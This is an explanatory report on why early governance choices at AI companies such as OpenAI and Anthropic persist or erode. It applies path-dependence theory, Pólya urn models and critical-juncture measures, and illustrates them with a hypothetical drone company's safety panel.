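# When early governance choices at AI companies last: path dependence and critical junctures in corporate governance

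## What does it mean for a company's early governance to last?

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can choose or replace those people. In most companies, investors own shares that let them vote for the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, started out differently. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit kept control, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's founders wrote a mission committee into the company's investment documents in 2021. By 2023, this had become a trust with the power to choose a growing share of the board.

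Both companies have since rewritten parts of those rules. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a new kind of company, in which every investor holds ordinary stock. Anthropic reworded its official purpose. Willison (2026), a programmer who read copies of its state filings, found that the stated aim of its AI changed from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to "the long term benefit of humanity" in later versions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a single new share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. But OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints every director of the for-profit company, and Anthropic's trust still elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Whether the early rules have lasted therefore depends on whether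 lasting means that their terms are unchanged or that the same bodies still choose most or all of the directors.

### Who controls a company, and who can change that

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of a company's business unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Shareholders do not run the company day to day, but by default they elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic pointed out in 2023, when explaining its structure, that nobody else has those rights.

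The founding document is the charter (formally, the certificate of incorporation), which sets the company's share classes, voting rights and special rights. The bylaws cover how the company is run, and under the Delaware Code they may not conflict with the charter.

A charter can create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. The class letters have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's Class N carries the right to appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's Class N carries no vote except where the law requires one. Unequal votes have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Founders usually hold the extra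 votes. Anthropic's Class T is unusual because it is a single share that elects most of the board but gives its holder no claim on the profits.

Whether an early governance choice lasts depends mostly on the rules for amending it. To change the charter of an ordinary company, the Delaware Code requires a board resolution and then the approval of a majority of the voting stock. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately and can block it. If the charter requires a larger majority for some action, only that larger majority can remove the requirement. A nonprofit without stock can change its charter much more easily, because a majority of its governing body is enough unless the charter gives members a vote. Bylaws are also easier to change, since shareholders can amend them and the charter may let directors do so too. A founder who wants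 a rule to last will therefore tie it to a class of shares and give those shares to someone unlikely to consent to its removal.

AI companies have built on three legal devices in particular.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and the Delaware Code requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors can therefore legally put other goals ahead of profit, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

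Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit chooses the directors of a for-profit company, but it need not own most of that company. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the for-profit when the 2025 restructuring closed. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds its special stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock.

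A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust whose aim matches the company's. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Class T stock as the foundation of the arrangement, because it lets the trustees elect directors.

The last two devices give power to people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter call these people "mission guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

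### Path dependence, broad and narrow

Social scientists who study why early choices hold usually use the term path dependence, in one of two senses. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) compares them. The broad sense, which Pierson takes from William Sewell, is that earlier events affect what can happen later. Hardly anyone would deny this, and it does not imply that a path is hard to leave, since an early event may matter precisely because it provokes a reaction in the other direction.

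In Margaret Levi's narrow sense of path dependence, once a country has started down a track, turning back is very hard. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber can move between branches but tends to follow the one on which she began. Pierson ties this to what economists call increasing returns, meaning that the benefit of an option grows, relative to its alternatives, the longer or more widely people use it.

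OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows the difference between the broad and narrow senses of path dependence. The nonprofit's directors used their founding power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fried and Reiter, 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the directors backed down, and they then came under pressure to resign. This is path dependence in the broad sense, because the firing would not have happened without the original structure. It is nearly the reverse of path dependence in the narrow sense, since the directors' use of their power made a further step in the same direction less likely.

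Here, path dependence means a process in which earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely and reversal harder. Such a process can end in lock-in, where no one able to change course is willing to accept the losses that would follow. This report needs that narrow sense to study which rules last, because the broad sense would count any outcome as confirmation, including a rule's abolition. Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) observes that an idea about small early shocks has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* adds that grouping different sources of change under one name leaves researchers with fewer explanations.

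On this definition, survival alone proves little. A rule may survive because nobody has tried to change it, or because it still suits everyone. It may also have been as hard to change on its first day as it is now, in which case it is entrenched but nothing has reinforced it. The sign of reinforcement is that a rule becomes harder to reverse over time. Anthropic designed its trust to work this way. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required goes up as the trust's powers grow. It is more difficult to establish whether rules also become harder to reverse without anyone planning it, simply because people have built on them.

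### Form, function and people

Suppose the founders of a delivery drone company write into its charter that a three-person safety panel, appointed by a charity, must approve every new model before it flies over a town. In the early years the panel employs two engineers, gets the crash data eight weeks in advance and rejects one model in five. Ten years later the clause is unchanged, but the company now changes its drones through weekly software updates, which don't count as "new models", and the panel's engineers have left. The charity struggles to find candidates who understand drones, so it appoints people the company suggests. Two of the three panel members also sit on the company's board, and the panel has approved everything for six years.

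A lawyer would find no difference between the two charters, but people living under the flight path have lost most of the protection. The charter still has formal persistence, meaning that its written structure remains in place, but it has lost functional persistence, meaning that the structure no longer produces the decisions its founders designed it to produce.

Six years of approvals do not show that the panel has lost its influence, however. The company's designers may have learned what the panel refuses and stopped proposing it, in which case the panel would be working better than ever. The panel still has influence if the company would have decided differently without it, but outsiders can seldom observe that.

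The text of a governance arrangement can also change while its function stays the same. In September 2026 Anthropic amended its charter to convert the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, but the trust's power over the board did not change.

A governance structure can last even when the people in office change. Anthropic's trust has outlasted most of its first trustees, as its founders intended. Of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was among the four serving in October 2026. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, had by then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Some rules, however, are tied to particular people from the start. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders' 50.1% share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

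Current arguments about OpenAI are largely about whether the nonprofit's control survives in function as well as in form. When the 2025 change went through, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported an objection that the nonprofit and the for-profit had virtually identical boards. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance. The campaign group Not For Private Gain thought that how OpenAI carried out the new terms might matter more than the terms themselves. A year later *OpenAI Report Card*, also a campaigning assessment, found that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the for-profit's board, and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". These are critics' verdicts, and shared directors do not prove that the nonprofit has lost control in practice. But with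 nine directors on both boards, it is harder to see how the nonprofit would ever overrule the company.

Even the written form can be hard to check. In early October 2026, the trust agreement behind Anthropic's structure was still not public, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The charter contained no mechanism for shareholders to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in a document that outsiders could not read.

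### Two expectations

One expectation is that founding choices become harder to change over time. Pierson argues that where returns increase, early events matter far more than later ones, and it gets steadily harder to switch to an alternative that was once within easy reach. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this, partly because formal institutions are hard to change and partly because people with authority can use it to gain more. Both reasons seem to apply to companies. A charter is hard to amend, and whoever benefits from a control right can often vote against its removal. Another of Pierson's reasons applies less well. Political results are ambiguous, so a poor arrangement can go unnoticed for a long time, but the managers of a company that must keep raising money learn fairly quickly what investors think of its rules.

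Many critics of the AI companies' structures instead expect commercial pressure to erode founding rules. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about public companies. In their account, a bidder offers a good price for a responsible company, planning to run it less responsibly. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that one holding will not decide the outcome and feeling no responsibility for it. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and drop the costly commitments themselves.

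The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by focusing on shareholders. Employees with equity, and suppliers such as Microsoft with a large stake in future profits, want those profits as much as any shareholder does, and an AI company cannot easily replace either group. The chapter calls them superstakeholders and expects them to pull both companies towards profit whatever the charter provides. The mechanism is plausible and fits the events at OpenAI in November 2023 well, but that is one episode at one company, and the chapter leaves open how Anthropic will fare.

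Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but add that they may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to override it on the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled conflicts in private. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. After a long fight, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently. The directors' power failed when they used it, without having eroded beforehand, and neither expectation quite allows for that.

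The same rule can also both harden and erode, if its text becomes harder to change while the decisions made under it come to resemble any other company's. If rules harden with age, an older rule should be safer than a newer one, whereas if commercial pressure erodes them, a rule should be in more danger the more money its removal would release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the rules have aged while the sums at stake have grown, so the two effects are hard to separate in those companies' histories.

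## What makes an early choice reinforce itself?

A founding rule becomes harder to reverse over time only if following it keeps giving people more to lose by dropping it. Pierson uses a simple probability model, an urn of coloured balls, to show how this can happen, then looks for causes that would have the same effect in real institutions.

### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn is a very large urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. It is named after George Pólya, who helped to introduce it in 1923.

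The first draw is as likely to be red as black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is two thirds. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, red's share of the four balls is equally likely to be a quarter, a half or three quarters.

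After n draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n + 1. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains that the share of red balls in any one urn eventually settles at some value, and that before the first draw, that value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. So a hundred urns would probably settle on a hundred different mixtures.

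Early draws do most to decide where red's share settles, and only because they come early, since every draw follows the same procedure. Just before draw n the urn holds n + 1 balls, of which R are red. A red draw makes red's share (R + 1)/(n + 2) and a black draw makes it R/(n + 2), a difference of 1/(n + 2). In this urn the expected final share always equals the current share (mathematicians call such a process a martingale), so the colour of the draw changes red's expected final share by the same amount. That amount is a third for the first draw, a twelfth for the tenth, and 1/102 for the hundredth.

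Pierson lists four features of self-reinforcing processes, drawn from the economist Brian Arthur. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start. A subsidy that would determine which of two technologies wins if given early may have no effect later. Early accidents do not cancel each other out. And the process may settle on an option that is worse in the long run than one that was passed over.

The urn is only a rough model of a company's charter, because it settles on a mixture of colours, whereas a founding rule is usually either in force or not. Suppose instead that the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After one red draw, the chance of another is then 4/5 instead of 2/3, and after two it is 9/10 instead of 3/4. With this stronger feedback, one colour eventually stops appearing, according to *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*.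 In about 54% of these urns, only the colour drawn first ever appears. Pierson thinks that models with just two possible end states are probably closer to many social processes than Pólya's original.

Someone who sees only the colours drawn from one Pólya urn cannot tell whether the early draws shaped the later ones or red was more likely all along. A coin with a fixed chance of heads, picked at random between 0 and 1, produces each sequence of heads and tails with exactly the same probability as the urn produces the matching sequence of reds and blacks, even though no toss affects any other. Each company likewise has only one history, so a researcher who wants to know whether a rule has reinforced itself has to look for the mechanism that reinforces it.

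### Four sources of increasing returns

Arthur named four sources of increasing returns in contests between technologies: high set-up costs, learning, coordination with other users, and expectations about which option will win. The economist Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions. Neither was writing about company charters, but each source has a counterpart there, which the imaginary drone company can illustrate. Its charter requires a panel appointed by a charity to approve every new model.

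To set up its panel, the company had to pay to draft the clause, find a willing charity and persuade investors to accept unfamiliar terms. Keeping the panel costs less than replacing it, which would mean paying for all of this again. That favours the existing rule, but there is no obvious reason for the cost of replacement to grow as the rule ages, and it shrinks relative to the value of a growing company. Legal fees of $20 million would be 2% of the value of a $1 billion company but 0.02% of a $100 billion one. Economists would also object that money already spent should not affect a decision about the future. Pierson answers that what people have built around an institution keeps yielding benefits, and a replacement might need heavy investment before it yielded as much.

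Learning grows as an institution ages. In the panel's first year, its members and the company's engineers argue about what counts as adequate crash data. By the fifth year they have a standard file that the panel can read in a week, and a new body would have to start from the beginning. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the information channels and codes an organisation needs with long-lasting capital equipment. But people also learn how to get round a rule. North observed that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. The drone designers also learned by doing when they found out that software updates did not count as new models. This kind of learning can protect a rule's text while destroying its function, because people who know how to avoid the panel don't need to repeal it.

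Coordination effects arise when an option becomes more useful as other people adopt it or build things that fit it. Cars, for example, became more useful as people built filling stations and repair shops. If the drone company's lender makes a loan conditional on the panel's approval of new models, the company can't abolish the panel without renegotiating the loan. An insurer may then base its premiums on the same approvals, and a town council may use them to grant flight permits. Each of these agreements adds someone the company would have to satisfy before dropping the rule.

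Coordination between companies, though, mostly favours the ordinary arrangement, a board elected by shareholders. Lawyers, banks and judges know how to deal with such a board, and each additional company that has one adds to the stock of precedents and standard contracts. A company with an unusual rule has to explain it to everyone new it deals with. Unless other companies copy the rule, this coordination, the largest source of increasing returns in corporate governance, may work against it.

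Expectations can reinforce a rule because people act on them in ways that help make them come true. An engineer who cares about safety may join the drone company because she expects the panel to last, and an investor who dislikes the panel may invest elsewhere for the same reason. The company ends up with more people who would object to abolishing the panel. Expectations can also weaken a rule. If everyone expects the panel to give way in its first serious dispute, few will want to side with it. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Each employee who threatened to leave for Microsoft made it more likely that the company would lose its staff, which gave the next employee less reason to stay. David places shared expectations among the main reasons history matters to organisations, because they let people coordinate without anyone directing them.

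North's larger claim was about a society's institutions as a whole, in which each organisation adapts to the others and so makes them harder to replace. Pierson concludes that path dependence is often stronger at that level than within a single organisation. This is a reason not to expect one company's charter to become as hard to change as a national legal system. The four sources can strengthen a founding rule, but mainly to the extent that outsiders make arrangements that depend on it.

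### Politics, markets and companies

Pierson argues that increasing returns are more common in politics than in markets, and harder to reverse there, partly because a dissatisfied person can do less alone. An employee with an annoying boss can look for another job, and an inventor can sell a better product without first winning a vote. A citizen who dislikes a law has to persuade many other people to act, and each of them is tempted to leave the work to someone else. Organising is hard at first and becomes easier once people expect it to succeed, so groups that get through the early stage often last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups limited to one sex. At the time of the count, 26 were still above the threshold, including 10 of the 40 founded before 1900.

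Shareholders are somewhere between employees and citizens. Those who dislike a rule at a listed company can usually sell their shares, but this leaves the rule in place and removes one of its critics. Changing the charter requires a vote, and a small shareholder gains little from organising one. This obstacle hardly exists in a private company with a dozen large investors. Collective action is therefore harder when shares are widely spread, and a rule could become harder to change simply because going public spreads the shares among more holders.

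Political institutions also bind people who never agreed to them, and those who hold office can use their power to change the rules in their favour. A small advantage can grow until opponents stop trying and the conflict is no longer visible. Pierson treats this as a source of path dependence distinct from the four Arthur identified. The argument applies to companies with little change. A charter binds the shareholders who voted against it, and a body that appoints directors can choose people who will defend its right to appoint them. Controlling owners may block changes for similar reasons.

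Political results are ambiguous partly because politics has nothing like a price, and a company with a mission has the same problem with its mission but not with its profits. The drone company's investors can work out each quarter what the panel costs in delayed launches, but nobody can count any accidents it prevented. Managers who study the panel's record will therefore see its costs much more easily than its benefits. Economists usually expect learning to correct mistakes, but here it may turn managers against a safety rule even when the rule is worth having.

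Pierson also thinks that politics lacks two things that help markets correct bad structures. The first is competition, which takes business away from badly structured companies but seldom threatens a badly designed ministry. The second is the long view of investors, who care about profits many years away. Politicians care about the next election. Pierson's example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Both correctives work better on companies, but competition acts on a company as a whole, so a company with an excellent product can do well for a long time despite an expensive rule in its charter.

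The last difference is that people design political institutions to resist change, while those with property rights over a firm can usually "remake their organizations as they choose", in Pierson's words. The political scientist Terry Moe explained that legislators who expect their opponents to take office may write rules so rigid that they cannot control the result themselves. A founder who expects investors to outnumber the founding team has the same motive, and can act on it by writing special share classes into the company's charter. But founders do not have to do this, so only some companies have this protection.

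### Would investors let a costly rule last?

Much of the case for increasing returns rests on examples of people stuck with a worse option. The economists S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted most of these examples. In 1995, their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separated three situations that other writers had treated as one, and all three could occur at the drone company. The founders might choose between two equally good charities, and the choice might last for decades without harming anyone. They might define "new model" sensibly and regret it later, when software updates unexpectedly became common. Or everyone might know that a better definition was available, at a cost well below its benefit, and still fail to adopt it. Only the last is a failure that someone could have corrected, which Liebowitz and Margolis call remediable and think is rare.

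Liebowitz and Margolis make their argument with one of Arthur's own examples. The first person to adopt technology A gains 10, and the first to adopt B gains 4. Both become more valuable as more people use them, but B improves faster and overtakes A once there are more than thirty users. If each newcomer looks only at the immediate gain, everyone picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this requires a strange distribution of knowledge, in which users know only their own next payoff while someone else knows that B is better and makes no money from knowing it. In a real market, whoever owned B could pay the early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. A landowner with the better site for a town could do the same by offering low rents to the first firms.

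Their main historical case is the contest between the videotape formats Betamax and VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975. VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977 with tapes that ran for four hours, and within months it was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. The reviews that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found no consistent difference in picture quality, and buyers preferred the longer tapes, contrary to the popular memory of Betamax as the better format that lost by bad luck. The history shows that a head start can fail when a rival has owners willing to invest in it, but increasing returns may still have played a part, since VHS went on to take nearly the whole market. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but conceded that "in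 nonmarket contexts less is known".

Pierson accepts much of this for firms choosing technologies or products, but replies that an unavoidable mistake can still explain why a society looks as it does. Many of the gains from increasing returns also fall outside any one firm, so no investor can collect them and use them to pay for a switch. This is clearest for institutions, because nobody can patent a better court system or raise venture capital to build one, and the financial markets that fund long-term investments depend on such institutions already existing.

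A charter that investors can price is more like the landowner's site than a court system, because the company has identifiable owners who gain if dropping a rule raises its value. Suppose the safety panel lowers the drone company's value by about 5%. Abolishing the panel would bring shareholders roughly $50 million when the company is worth $1 billion, and roughly $5 billion when it is worth $100 billion. For the panel to become harder to remove over time, the cost of removing it would have to grow at least as fast as that gain. Legal fees, retraining and a renegotiated loan are unlikely to grow a hundredfold. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument here. Arthur's four sources may preserve rules that cost investors little, but on their own they should not preserve a very expensive one.

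The market may remove good rules as well as bad ones. Liebowitz and Margolis judge an outcome by everyone's gains and losses, while investors count only their own. If the panel prevents deaths among people who own no shares, abolishing it could raise the share price and leave society worse off. The people under the flight path could in principle pay the company to keep the panel, but there are too many of them to organise a payment. Pierson's point about benefits that fall outside the firm applies here, so a rule that serves the public is less likely to last.

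Investors who want to remove the rule also need a veto holder who will sell. If the person with the veto wants money, a large enough offer will probably succeed. A charity with a legal duty to a stated purpose may be unable or unwilling to sell. In a footnote, Liebowitz and Margolis mention a related possibility, credited to the economist Oliver Williamson, that people sometimes make an arrangement hard to alter on purpose, to hold one another to a political bargain. Investors who bought drone shares at a discount because of the panel made a similar bargain. Such a rule could survive even when removing it would release billions of dollars. Its strength would depend on the terms of the veto and the character of the people who hold it, and might not grow over time.

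### Power and legitimacy

Rules can therefore last without increasing returns. In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, Mahoney (2000) distinguished four kinds of explanation for why institutions persist. People may keep an institution because they would lose more than they gained by changing it. Arthur's sources fall under this explanation. The institution may also serve a function in a wider system. Those who benefit from it may be powerful enough to keep it against everyone else's wishes. Or people may believe that it is right. A rule may survive for a different reason than the one it was created for. The drone company's founders may have created the panel to reassure town councils, and it may survive because the engineers have come to believe in it.

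The distinction is useful in practice because each kind of support fails in a different way.

| What keeps the rule | At the drone company | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Replacing the panel would cost more than it saved | The company grows and the savings overtake the cost |
| Function | Insurers and town councils rely on the panel's approval | Government inspectors take over the work |
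| Power | The charity can veto any change to the clause | The charity loses its veto or appoints people who will not use it |
| Legitimacy | Staff think that an outside check is right | Later recruits regard the panel as a formality |

Power and legitimacy can also reinforce themselves. *The Development of Political Institutions*, a book about why political rules last and decay, discusses "increasing returns to power", in which the people an institution favours have an interest in doing what is needed to keep it. The book also argues that belief in an institution can result from obeying it as well as lead to obedience. A manager who has sent twenty designs to the safety panel may come to see its approval as a normal part of the job, whatever she thought of it at first. In these cases a rule becomes harder to reverse over time without becoming more profitable.

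A choice can also have one kind of support without the other. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but the staff did not accept the decision. When a right has never been used, there is little evidence of whether the people affected would tolerate its use.

Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist, objected that theories of path dependence made stability look too automatic, when people may have to keep working and bargaining to maintain it. By 2010 Mahoney had moved closer to this view, writing with Thelen that nothing about institutional arrangements was automatic or self-reinforcing. *The Development of Political Institutions* treats this as an overcorrection. People who benefit from a rule do have a reason to defend it, although they may fail to act or lose. This seems right for companies, where even a well-protected rule needs upkeep. Someone has to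 fill the vacancies on the drone panel, pay its engineers, ask for the crash data and occasionally say no to a launch.

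## How can a critical juncture be told from an ordinary decision?

Learning, vetoes and loyalty can preserve a rule only after somebody has chosen it, and most company decisions have no lasting effects. Political scientists use the term critical juncture for the rare periods when decisions do have lasting effects. They have often applied it loosely, to almost any upheaval that preceded the outcome they wanted to explain. Used that way, the term does little to distinguish critical junctures from ordinary decisions at companies, where a founding, a funding round and a boardroom fight can all look decisive afterwards.

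### What makes a period critical

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture more strictly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome being studied than choices made before or after it. The period has to be short relative to the effects that follow, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome observed a century later but not for one observed the next year.

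At a critical juncture, the economic, cultural and organisational constraints on powerful people loosen, so they have more feasible options and their choices have larger consequences. Capoccia and Kelemen call this contingency, which they distinguish from randomness, and treat it as the mark of a juncture. Brian Arthur had imagined an island where cars arrive before there is any rule of the road, and small accidents, such as dogs running in front of drivers, decide which side everyone ends up on. In Europe, governments often decided. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests took the French standard to the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. Companies are closer to the European case, since a handful of founders, directors and investors settle what goes into a charter.

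A researcher also has to specify what the juncture is critical for. A period that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged, and an institution can face its own juncture while everything around it is stable. At the imaginary drone company, a takeover might replace the whole board without changing the safety panel, while a lawyer's redefinition of "new model" might decide the panel's future when little else is changing. Similarly, OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 could be a juncture for the nonprofit's practical control over the chief executive but not for its legal right to appoint directors.

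A decision can be important, even indispensable, without being a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen show this with the European Union's legal system. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The article brought the court a steady supply of cases, and the court, national judges and litigants all gained by using it. The court issued landmark rulings in 1963, letting individuals rely on European law in national courts, and in 1964, placing European law above national law.

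The EU's legal order could not have developed without those rulings, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that they were a critical juncture. The court always had a motive to expand European law and plenty of cases in which to do it, so it might well have reached the same position later. By contrast, the negotiators in Rome could easily have left Article 177 out. By this standard, a clause that investors would have insisted on within a year anyway is an ordinary decision, even if a lot comes to depend on it.

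When slow pressure crosses a threshold, the result is what Capoccia and Kelemen call a tipping point, which is not a critical juncture either. If each funding round adds investors who dislike the safety panel, the company becomes steadily more likely to abolish it, and the final vote may decide little even if it is dramatic.

### Two measures, with numbers

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. One of them, temporal leverage, is the length of the effect divided by the length of the juncture. Their example draws on the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of the thirty days before Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933. That juncture lasted one month and the regime that followed lasted twelve years, or 144 months, which gives a ratio of 144. The ratio for the European court's doctrines is much lower. National courts and governments accepted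 them gradually between 1963 and 1979, so the supposed juncture lasted sixteen years. Counting the effect from 1979 until Capoccia and Kelemen published in 2007 gives 28 years and a ratio of 1.75.

The probability jump is the rise in the outcome's probability over the juncture, with extra weight if the outcome is nearly certain by the end. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% years in advance can therefore be more critical than one that raises it from 90% to 95% a few hours before the event. For January 1933, Capoccia and Kelemen write only that the probability of a consolidated Nazi regime rose dramatically. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 30% at its lowest point that month and 90% at the end, a jump of 60 percentage points.

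One way to combine the two measures is this score:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability just before or during the juncture, P₁ is the probability after it, T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the length of the effect, and ln is the natural logarithm. With the invented probabilities, January 1933 scores 0.6/1.105 × 4.97, or about 2.7. The logarithm keeps events from scoring highest merely because they are old. If the Nazi regime had lasted 24 years, the score would have risen only to about 3.1.

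The score is zero if an effect has lasted exactly as long as the juncture and negative if it has lasted less long, which makes it awkward to apply to young companies. Anthropic's founders took about two years, from 2021 to 2023, to turn a mission committee into a trust, and about three years have passed since. Even if those two years had taken the trust's survival from impossible to certain, the score could not yet exceed ln(3/2), or about 0.4. Counting only one week of signatures as the juncture would raise that maximum to about 5, so the result depends heavily on when the researcher decides the juncture began and ended. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make people state what they already assume when they argue that one event mattered more than another, not because they want historians to calculate scores.

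### Near misses

Many definitions treat a critical juncture as a moment of change. Capoccia and Kelemen object that if change was possible, and people seriously considered it but narrowly rejected it, the period was just as open as one that ended in change. They call such cases near misses.

This is why their formula starts from the lowest probability during the juncture. Suppose the drone company's investors try to abolish the safety panel. Before the dispute, the panel has a 95% chance of surviving the next ten years. During the dispute that chance falls as low as 40%, and after the investors lose the vote it returns to 95%. Comparing only the figures from before and after would show no change, even though the panel's chance of survival rose 55 points from its lowest point.

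Leaving out near misses distorts conclusions about causes. Imagine that investors at 40 companies try to abolish a safety panel and succeed at 20. At 15 of those 20, the chief executive had threatened to resign. A researcher who studied only those 20 companies might conclude that such threats cause panels to be abolished. But if chief executives made the same threat at 15 of the 20 companies that kept their panel, the threats made no visible difference, and the researcher has to look for another cause. Capoccia's own study of Europe between the wars avoided this mistake by including democracies whose leaders held off a breakdown as well as those that collapsed.

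Critical junctures are especially hard to identify when they left a rule unchanged. A charter looks the same whether a rule survived by one vote or was never challenged, and private companies rarely announce the proposals they reject. A history based on official filings will include the amendments but miss most of the proposals that narrowly failed. This makes the surviving rules look more secure than they were and hides why they survived.

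### Arguing about what could have happened

Calling a choice critical implies two counterfactual claims, that the people involved could have chosen differently and that a different choice would have changed the outcome. In a later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia turns these claims into research tasks. The researcher has to find out who the key decision-makers were, which options they really had, how close they came to choosing another one, and what would probably have followed if they had.

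Above all, a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. It should use an option that people considered and narrowly rejected. Mahoney adds that theory would have to have predicted they would choose it. The consequences should also be fairly close in time, because over decades too many other things would have changed as well.

Turner's account of January 1933 meets these conditions. Turner names about a dozen people whose decisions mattered. A military regime was a possible alternative that month, though a return to full democracy was already out of reach. The army could keep public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Turner also investigated whether powerful interests had steered these men behind the scenes, which would mean they had not chosen freely, and concluded from the documents that they had acted on their own preferences.

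Arguments about what a company could have chosen instead can rest on evidence, because there may be as much evidence about a rejected option as about the chosen one. This would include draft charters, board minutes and investors' offers. An alternative clause was viable if someone with authority proposed it at the time, the people whose consent it needed would have agreed, and the company could have raised money under it.

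If similar people in a similar position at another company made the other choice, that company's history can sometimes replace speculation about what would have happened. But Capoccia and Kelemen warn that people learn from earlier cases. A founder who has watched a rival's board collapse will write different rules because of it, so the two companies are not independent trials.

### Was the choice really open?

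Some scholars think that this approach overstates the role of choice. The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons emphasise "critical antecedents", differences that existed between cases before a shared juncture and combined with people's choices to produce different outcomes. *Introduction* (Collier and Munck 2022), the opening chapter of a book on critical junctures, describes an example by James Robinson. The colonisation of the Americas gave several European powers new opportunities for wealth at the same time. Their colonies developed differently partly because Britain was a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal were absolute monarchies, and partly because indigenous societies varied in density and organisation.

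For companies, this means looking at who held which rights before the crisis. Suppose two companies have the same safety rule in their charters, and both lose their main funder in the same month. At one, a charity can veto changes to the charter, and at the other the founders can rewrite it alone. If the rule survives only at the company with the veto, the crisis cannot explain the difference, since both companies went through it. The difference probably comes from the earlier decision to give the charity a veto.

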